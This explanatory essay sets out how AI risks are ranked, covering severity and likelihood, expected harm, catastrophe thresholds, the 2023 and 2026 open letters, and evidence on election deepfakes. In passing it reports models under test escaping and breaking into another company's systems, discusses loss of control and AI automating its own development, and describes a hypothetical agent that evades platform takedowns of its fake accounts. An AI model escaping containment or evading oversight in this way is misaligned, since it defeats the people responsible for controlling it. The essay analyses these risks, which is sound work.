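# How AI risks are ranked: generated content, growing capability, autonomy and social disruption

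## The four kinds of risk and how a priority is set

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in many ways, and governments, companies and researchers have to decide which risks to deal with first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a catalogue of 1,725 documented risks. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the paper, and his colleagues had collected them from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them under 24 headings, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-built weapons and the concentration of power. No legislature or safety team can work equally hard on all these risks, so they end up prioritizing some over others, even if nobody writes the order down.

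People disagree about which AI risk should rank highest. Some think the main danger is generated text, images, audio and video that deceive, humiliate or defraud people. Others give priority to the growing capability of AI systems, to systems acting without supervision, or to slow changes in work and power. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it arises because rankings use different labels and measures.

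### Four labels that overlap

Content harm is harm an AI system causes through its output. For example, a stranger clones a man's voice from an online video, then uses it to phone his mother and ask her to transfer money. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public guide to the 24 headings, lists this kind of impersonation under fraud and scams, alongside humiliating and sexual imagery.

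Capability growth is the rise in what AI systems can do. It is a source of risk because it increases the harm that misuse or failure could cause, even if users are no more malicious than before. For example, last year's chatbot could explain a home router's manual to a teenager, and this year's can also find a vulnerability in the router's software and write a program to exploit it.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each action. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar and a payment card could book a non-refundable flight for the wrong week before its owner has looked. This kind of assistant is called an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a browser or an account to pursue a task over many steps.

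Social disruption is change to employment, institutions or the distribution of power that comes from wide use of AI. For example, every accountancy firm in a city might give software the bookkeeping that trainees used to do, leaving a school-leaver there unable to find a first job some years later. No single output or incident would have caused this, and each firm's decision would have been ordinary.

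Generated content is a channel through which harm reaches people, growing capability is a cause of harm, autonomy is a mode of operation, and social disruption is an outcome. People argue about the four as if they were rivals, but a single harm can involve several of them, so it makes little sense to ask whether content or capability is the greater danger.

Suppose an AI agent runs several hundred fake accounts before a local referendum. Its posts are generated content, and they persuade voters whom an older model could not have persuaded, which reflects growing capability. Nobody reads the posts before they go out, and the agent opens a new account whenever the platform closes one, which is autonomy. If residents stop believing anything they read about the town's affairs, that is social disruption. Because the episode fits all four categories, an analyst who files it under content may count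 it as another reason to rank content first, and a colleague who files it under autonomy may disagree.

Researchers who work with the 24 headings have met the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues list "dangerous capabilities" separately from "weapons and cyberattacks", but acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. The catalogue handles such overlaps by listing each risk only under the heading that seemed most relevant. It also splits content harm across at least five headings (toxic content, false information, loss of a shared reality, disinformation campaigns, fraud). If a survey asks people to name their three greatest worries, the votes for content harm are split among these headings, and each may rank near the middle even if their combined total would rank first.

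Autonomy and capability are especially hard to separate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models, defines "long-range autonomy" as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a grave threat such as a cyberattack. By that definition, an incompetent system has no long-range autonomy, even if nobody supervises it. Autonomy here has the broader sense of operating with little supervision, so even an incompetent system can be highly autonomous.

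Saying that one of the four risks "comes first" therefore makes most sense as a claim about where to intervene. One can label or remove outputs, change what models can do, change the permissions people give them, or change the institutions that have to absorb the disruption. Any of these might work against the fake accounts, and choosing between them depends on other criteria.

### What puts one risk above another

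Severity is the size of a harm if it happens, and likelihood is the chance that it does. Both are hard to express for AI. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The severity scale had five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Experts spread 100 percentage points across the five levels, so they could put most of the points on a modest harm and a few on a disaster. The researchers admit that harms at the same level are not always equally severe across areas. The scale puts an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove at the same level as 1 million deaths, but it may be as severe as 100 million.

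Likelihood has a different weakness, which is that some risks have no history from which to estimate it. Cybercrime does, but the concentration of power through AI and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended do not. The experts disagreed more about risks of this kind.

A probability also means little without a time horizon. Saeri and colleagues chose five years, from September 2025 to September 2030, because it is short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough to allow for a sudden jump in capability or use. A shorter horizon favours harms that are already happening, while a longer one requires more guesswork because it includes harms that depend on systems nobody has built yet.

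Two harms of equal size can rank differently if only one of them can be reversed. Nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a bank can refund a stolen transfer. One of OpenAI's five criteria for close tracking is that a harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Social disruption fits this criterion poorly because it is slow and people disagree about whether it can be remedied.

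Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what was already possible without it. Forgers faked photographs long before image models existed, so the total damage from fake photographs overstates what AI has contributed. OpenAI applies a similar test when it asks whether an outcome is "net new" compared with a baseline such as the tools available in 2021. An outcome counts as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost, or for that kind of person, so cheap and plentiful forgery might count even though forgery in general would not. California's 2025 act on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, makes a related distinction. As the law firm Goodwin explained in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible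 information and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

If a company compares each new model only with last year's, the baseline shifts every year, and increases in risk that each look small may add up to a large one. Comparing every model with the same fixed year avoids this. OpenAI has nonetheless reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, because such a release raises the risk that exists regardless of what OpenAI does. Among other conditions, it must announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

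Tractability is how easily a risk can be reduced, and considering it can reverse a ranking. No available measure may reduce the worst danger on a list, while a moderate one may be easy to fix. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they left tractability out. Their ranking reflects perceived danger and does not weigh the costs and benefits of acting. They suggest that a catastrophic risk that is hard to mitigate may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment or preparing society to cope. Readers often confuse a ranking of dangers with a ranking of where to spend money next.

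The last factor in setting a priority is who bears the harm. A loss of 10 million dollars to one insurer and a loss of 1,000 dollars to each of 10,000 pensioners have the same total, even though the harm is distributed differently. The people exposed to a risk also tend not to be the ones who control it. The experts in the Delphi study judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and placed the main responsibility for acting on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that ranks risks by what could hurt the company will produce a different list from a consumer body that ranks them by what hurts its members.

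### Expected harm, with an invented example

The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is expected harm:

expected harm = size of the harm × probability that it happens in a stated period

If a harm could vary in size, the expected harm is the sum of each possible size multiplied by its probability. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by this likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to it.

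The figures in this example are invented. Harm A, such as a steady run of small frauds, is certain to cost 10 million units every year. Harm B, such as an attack on a payment system, would cost 1 billion units at once and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. B's expected harm is 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million units a year, the same as A's. If the chance of B is 0.1% instead, its expected harm falls to 1 million units a year, a tenth of A's.

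Now let B's chance start at 1% and double every year, as it might if the attack depends on a fast-growing capability. Over five years the chances are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, which add up to 31%. The summed expected harm of B is then about 310 million units, against 50 million for A. (This treats B as something that can happen more than once. If it could happen only once, the chance of its happening within the five years would be about 28%, and the figure about 280 million.)

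Both changes can also happen at once. If the chance of B starts at 0.1% and doubles yearly, A is still ahead after five years, by 50 million to 31 million, but B is ahead after six, by 63 million to 60 million. Two analysts could agree on every fact about these harms, including the rate of growth, and still rank them differently because one looked at five years and the other at six.

Experience is little help in estimating B's annual probability, the number that matters most. If B has a steady 1% chance each year, five years will pass without an attack about 95% of the time; if the chance is 0.1%, about 99.5% of the time. Five quiet years are therefore almost as likely under one estimate as the other, but A and B tie at 1%, while A leads easily at 0.1%. Anyone arguing about a danger that has not yet happened has this problem. People who worry about B have to defend a probability and a growth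 rate, whereas those who worry about A can cite actual costs.

The example leaves out most of the other criteria. It ignores reversibility, although a society may survive losing 10 million units a year indefinitely but never recover from losing a billion at once. It also leaves out who bears the harm, how large either harm would have been without AI, and whether anyone can do something about it. It holds A constant, though frauds can grow too, and it treats the two harms as unrelated, though the same improvement in a model might increase both. The doubling also can't continue for long, because a chance that starts at 1% passes 100% in the eighth year, so an analyst who extends a trend like this has to say when its growth will slow.

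### Three bars for the gravest harm

Many rankings are made without estimating expected harm. Their makers choose a threshold, keep the risks that could cross it, and set the rest aside or hand them to another team. How high they set the threshold therefore determines much of the ranking.

California's threshold is the lowest of three prominent examples. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin notes that the harm must come from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same figures. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its wording is slightly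 narrower because it mentions deaths but not injuries.

OpenAI uses a much higher bar for its own purposes: its *Preparedness Framework* calls a harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Delphi study sets an even higher death threshold for its catastrophic level, which also includes harms with no natural unit of measurement, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

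| Who set the bar | People | Money | One incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | no, but the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy for close tracking |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | no, experts judged harm over five years |

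Three more invented cases show how much the result depends on the threshold. In the first, criminals with cloned voices steal $4 billion a year in small sums. In the second, one cyberattack on a hospital network kills 60 people. In the third, offices stop hiring, and workers lose $300 billion in wages over five years. Only the cyberattack is catastrophic under California's threshold, because neither the thefts nor the lost wages come from a single incident. Under the Delphi threshold, only the lost wages are catastrophic. They also reach OpenAI's dollar figure, but OpenAI might still not list them because it also requires the harm to be immediate or irremediable. Although the thefts have far more victims than the cyberattack, they meet none of the three thresholds.

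The thefts, which come to $20 billion over five years, would have crossed an earlier financial threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion during pilot tests, partly because estimates of the damage from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. The level below still ends at $10 billion, so the scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the thefts fall into it. Raising the threshold was reasonable, since a level called "catastrophic" is of little use if ordinary years reach it. But it also lowers the rating of harms that are large, familiar and spread over many people, as much content harm is.

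The thresholds also weigh lives against money differently. Dividing each threshold's dollar figure by its number of people gives $20 million per person in California, roughly $100 million in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and $100,000 on the Delphi scale. None of the drafters presents these ratios as the value of a life. But on the Delphi scale, a disaster that killed 500,000 people and cost little would rank one level below a $150 billion loss that killed no one, which helps move financial harms up the ranking.

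Averaging the levels distorts in another direction, because it underrates rare disasters if the average is read as expected harm. Suppose one harm is certain to be "substantial", the third level, which ends at $100 million. Another is 90% likely to be negligible and 10% likely to be catastrophic, which means at least $100 billion. The average level is 3 for the first harm and 1.4 for the second. But the second has an expected cost of at least $10 billion, which is at least a hundred times that of the first.

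OpenAI defends its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. That is a reasonable way to run a company. But outsiders are misled if they take the list of risks that could meet this bar for a list of the most damaging ones, because a harm can be too scattered to make the list and still do more damage in a decade than anything on it.

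The thresholds also change. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of the California bill put the figure at more than 100 people. Legislators halved it before passing the act. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing text.

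## The open letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers to humanity as a whole, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter presented its reasons as four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away every job, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The first three questions correspond to content harm, social disruption and capability growth. The fourth is about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. This becomes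 more likely as systems gain autonomy.

The letter did not rank its questions, but its main remedy, a pause in training, in effect put capability first. A pause would not have stopped propaganda written with GPT-4, which was already on sale, or employers who were using it to replace staff. Further down, the letter addressed those problems by calling on developers and policymakers to set up measures including new regulators, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

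The drafters cited, among other works, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. In a reply on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), they gave priority to harms that were already happening and named three: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" was also harmful, because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and shifts blame from the company to the machine.

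The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the reply suggests. Gebru and her co-authors supported watermarking and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions alone. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Their charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated, since its first question was about propaganda, and both watermarks and liability bear on synthetic media. But the letter did leave out exploited workers and appropriated data. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk had signed the letter.

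Two months later a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, gathered signatures for a single sentence. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at launch. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, but no leaders from Meta. Unlike the earlier letter, the statement did not mention propaganda or jobs, or call for any particular measure. It compared extinction with pandemics and nuclear war but not with fraud or deepfakes, so a person could sign it and still want more police working on cloned voices. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said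 in the release that people also had to deal with immediate risks, including misinformation.

### Does one fear crowd out another?

Critics of both letters hold that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They assume that attention is scarce, that talk of catastrophe takes it from other subjects, and that policymakers act on what gets attention. If all three assumptions are true, the extinction statement could have hurt victims of deepfakes even though none of its signatories spoke against helping them.

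Some critics add that the distraction is deliberate. Bender told the BBC that companies tell people to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit labour, as the UW Tech Policy Lab reported in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But a sincere warning would draw attention away from other subjects just as much as a cynical one.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is scarce. Price (2024), who defends taking extinction seriously in *Big bang, low bar*, grants that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose how to use them. But attention to one AI risk does not necessarily reduce attention to the others, because the total attention that AI receives can grow. For example, a newspaper might hire its first AI reporter because of the extinction statement, and she might then spend most of her year on deepfakes. *Worries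 About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues more generally that one worry about AI tends to strengthen the others.

Displacement is the premise that researchers have tested most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

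The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

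The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about them. On a five-point scale, the rating of AI's capability to cause such threats rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the displacement premise were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
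|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| How large would the impact be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly not |
| How large would the impact be? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |

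Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant after the correction. The third study did not reproduce the one negative estimate, a drop in perceived impact in the second study. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in the second rated only one randomly drawn statement of each kind. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

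This is good evidence against a simple version of the premise, in which a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or false information. It is weaker evidence about whether risks compete for limited attention, because participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The first two studies also included a ranking task, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published test of the distraction claim on the ratings. They also measured the effect of seeing five headlines in one sitting, which may differ from the effect of three years of news. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

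The participants were not allocating research budgets or choosing which bills to put to a vote, so the experiments cannot show whether policy follows attention. Showing displacement in policy would require finding a grant or bill on present harms that lost its place to one on catastrophe. California's 2025 act on frontier models shows that legislators will write a law around catastrophic risk, but not that a law against fraud failed because of it. By contrast, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation.

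Warnings about catastrophe may not win more public attention than warnings about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that people become more concerned about AI's effects on jobs, relationships or mental health. If politicians respond to voters, present harms are more likely to get political attention.

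The displacement argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the displaced subject deserved the attention more. Setting priorities is meant to move effort from small dangers to large ones. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that might end the species. With eight billion lives at stake, even that chance gives an expected loss of 800 people.

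One objection is that if a danger's size alone were enough, any danger, however fanciful, could command attention. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork that only looks mathematical. Price's answer is that choices about novel risks always rest on rough, contested estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His principle is a persuasive reason not to dismiss extinction, but it does not settle how to divide a budget, which also depends on how tractable each risk is. Price himself wants one community to work on near and distant risks together.

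### What the insiders asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped and broken into another company's systems. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the number passed 1,200 within days. The signatories, all of whom worked for frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

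The 2026 letter asked for less than the 2023 letter, which called for a pause. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so later. They did not specify the tools, but one might be a way for a government to check that a rival country's data centres are not running a forbidden training job. US officials could already delay or suspend individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks and that officials had forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The signatories wanted a way to slow every leading developer together, which they found was missing, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

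The central risk in the statement is that AI companies may soon automate AI research, so that systems help build their successors and capability grows faster than anyone can understand or control. The statement does not mention propaganda, jobs or synthetic media, all prominent in 2023, or use the word "extinction". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that leaving the full threat unspecified was a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on what it was. The omission of content harm is therefore poor evidence that the signatories thought it trivial, although someone who read only this statement would not learn that generated content was a danger.

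The people making the argument had also changed. In 2023 a non-profit had addressed the laboratories from outside and invited anyone to sign. By 2026 the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed the extinction statement. Dawn Song, another signatory of 2023, was now a vice president at Meta. Laura Weidinger of Google signed too. She was lead author of a 2021 paper on the ethical and social harms of language models that the pause letter had cited, so the list included people who had not always put extinction first. These employees know unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but their employers stand to gain or lose from whatever rules follow.

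### The case against the warnings

Gebru had not changed her mind by October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology leaders of marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent while they lobby to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own ends. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture too, but interprets him to mean that large firms want regulation because it would shut out smaller rivals. The two critics use the same term for nearly opposite plans, avoiding rules and obtaining them. The July request is too general to confirm either plan.

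Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the claim that the fear is invented by pointing out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the big firms are just as worried. Big Technology adds that the warnings make poor marketing, because they invite pauses when the firms need growth to justify their valuations. These are strong points against the claim. By September, some long-standing sceptics were also taking the warnings more seriously. Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thought a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found his account of the laboratories plausible.

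One criticism applies even if the letters' signers are sincere. A writer in The Nation objects that fear of runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. His example is Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that the Israeli army used a tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. A mechanism for pacing automated research would not affect a system like that, which does what its operators want and is already in use.

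*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an essay that Amodei published in September. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he objects that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes its chief executive a bad choice to decide how fast everyone should go. Soon after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that companies already control their own release dates, and that none of the essay's supporters had yet named a model they would delay. The July signatories had an answer to this, which was that each firm is under pressure not to slow down alone. They also partly met Karpf's objection by turning to a government. But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now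 chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

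## Generated disinformation in elections since 2024

The first question in the 2023 pause letter was whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda. Elections put that question to a practical test within a year. More than 2 billion people went to the polls in 2024, according to Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI (quoted in UKTN, 2024). Elections are a better test of harm from generated content than most events because they have a known date and a recorded result. Many researchers were also watching the 2024 elections.

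### The forecast, step by step

Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023), a typical forecast, reported that warnings about existential threats had overshadowed what many experts considered a much more imminent risk, a "near-certain rise in misinformation". (Misinformation here means any false information, and disinformation means false information spread deliberately.) In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked the two together as the most severe short-term global risk.

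The forecast depends on a chain of six steps. Fakes become cheaper because a forger who once needed an actor and a video editor now needs only a prompt, so forgers make thousands of them. The new fakes also look and sound better than the old ones, and forgers can write a different version for each kind of voter. Some voters who see them come to believe something false, and some of those voters vote differently or stay at home.

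In a hypothetical example, if 5% of a million eligible voters see a fake, 10% of those come to believe it, and 5% of the believers change their vote, the fake changes 250 votes. Making ten times as many fakes would not change more votes unless more people saw or believed them.

### What researchers counted in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 elections worldwide. They asked whether someone had meant to deceive in each case and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

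Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Some cases in this group could still do harm, such as chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses. For each deceptive case, a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most.

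The cost estimate is good evidence about single fakes but weaker for large numbers of them. At $300 each, 39 fakes would cost less than $12,000. But 10,000 versions for 10,000 kinds of voter would cost $3 million, and a language model could write them for very little. The database can't reliably show whether anyone did this, because it contains only what journalists and researchers noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small total could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that many entries are missing. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries.

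By May 2024, Alan Turing Institute researchers had found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. The researchers later counted 16 confirmed viral items during Britain's general election that July and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In the United States, they also found groups of AI-run accounts that posed as voters and spread conspiracy theories, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*.

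The Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Its two main reasons were that there was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

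Older methods of deception were more common than AI-generated content. Among the falsehoods it documented about the US election, the News Literacy Project, a US non-profit, found cheap fakes, such as slowed-down speech or a misleading cut, seven times as often as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a ratio of more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the US campaign's last weeks, about pet-eating and federal hurricane relief.

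### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire's Democratic primary received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote, according to Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the clone, and the magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. By December 2024, the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, PolitiFact reported.

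The call is the best-known deceptive deepfake of that year, yet it depended on AI for only some of the steps in the forecast. AI made the recording cheap, but hiring a voice impersonator for $250 would have added only one cent per voter across 25,000 voters. Everyone heard the same recording, so the consultant did not use AI's ability to produce many versions or tailor them. The call reached voters through automated dialling, a much older technology that US regulators already policed.

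The call could only work on voters who believed that the president was phoning in person to ask people not to vote. Nobody knows how many believed it. If it had kept one recipient in a hundred from voting, 250 votes would have been lost. Journalists and officials exposed the call quickly, and PolitiFact noted that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A similar call on the eve of a close general election would be more dangerous, because there would be little time to correct a falsehood about whether or how to vote.

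### Supply, demand and reach

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued before these elections that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Its main reason was that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. Anyone who wants false stories that suit their side can already find more than they have time to read. Most internet users consume very little misinformation, while a small group of active partisans consumes most of it. *Generative AI and elections*, by Simon and Altay, later applied the argument to elections.

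Simon, Altay and Mercier accept the first two steps of the chain, that AI makes false content cheaper to produce and could increase its supply. But they argue that people will not see much more of it as a result, because attention is finite and new fakes compete with old ones for it. This fits well with the Turing Institute's finding that the audience for deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

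The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire fits this argument less well, because it reached Democrats who weren't looking for a message telling them not to vote. Demand limits what people search for and share, but it has less influence over what others send to their phones. The argument is also mainly about whether falsehoods convert opponents, but elections depend on turnout too. A fake that changes no one's mind might still make the people who believe it angrier and more likely to vote.

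The three researchers point out that Photoshop has long let people make convincing fakes, and that most voters would never see better-quality misinformation because they do not consume it. AI can also help reliable news outlets. Because people consume so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. This is a strong argument about what people believe on average, but it is less reassuring about a single forged recording released the night before a vote.

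They also doubt that finer targeting would help much. Generative AI does not by itself improve the systems that deliver messages to particular people, and studies of personalised political advertising have found small effects at best. They think people are hard to persuade in general, which would weaken the last two steps of the chain however good the content became. Language models have since shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, so this part of the argument is less secure than it was in 2023.

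*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were rarer than journalists and fact-checkers expected. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes are rare partly because of rules and norms that could weaken. The $6 million fine imposed on the robocall's organiser would then help explain why nobody copied him.

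Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and the effects could be worse elsewhere. Taiwan, itself a wealthy democracy, is a small counter-example. In January 2024, deepfake videos there promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Carr and Köhler report that Microsoft called the China-based operation behind the videos its first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. People exposed the deception quickly there too.

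### Canada in 2025 and the US midterms of 2026

The 2024 counts included only fakes that somebody had noticed. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) instead ran a detector over 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit, covering six days around the April 2025 federal election. The detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. On X the share was 7.9%, but those images drew only 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Many of the flagged images were jokes or illustrations, or had nothing to do with politics.

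In a check on 1,220 images of known origin, the detector correctly classified 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the fakes. If the same error rates applied to the whole sample, the true share of AI images would be about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images would be real. These errors are too small to change the main result, which provides better support than any of the 2024 counts for the argument that reach limits the effect of fakes.

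But one finding supports the forecast. Realistic fabrications that resembled news photographs were uncommon, yet they drew more views than most other political deepfakes, so quality may matter. Livernoche and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers to keep out spam, so they could have missed an operation that used newly created accounts. They also did not measure audio or private messages.

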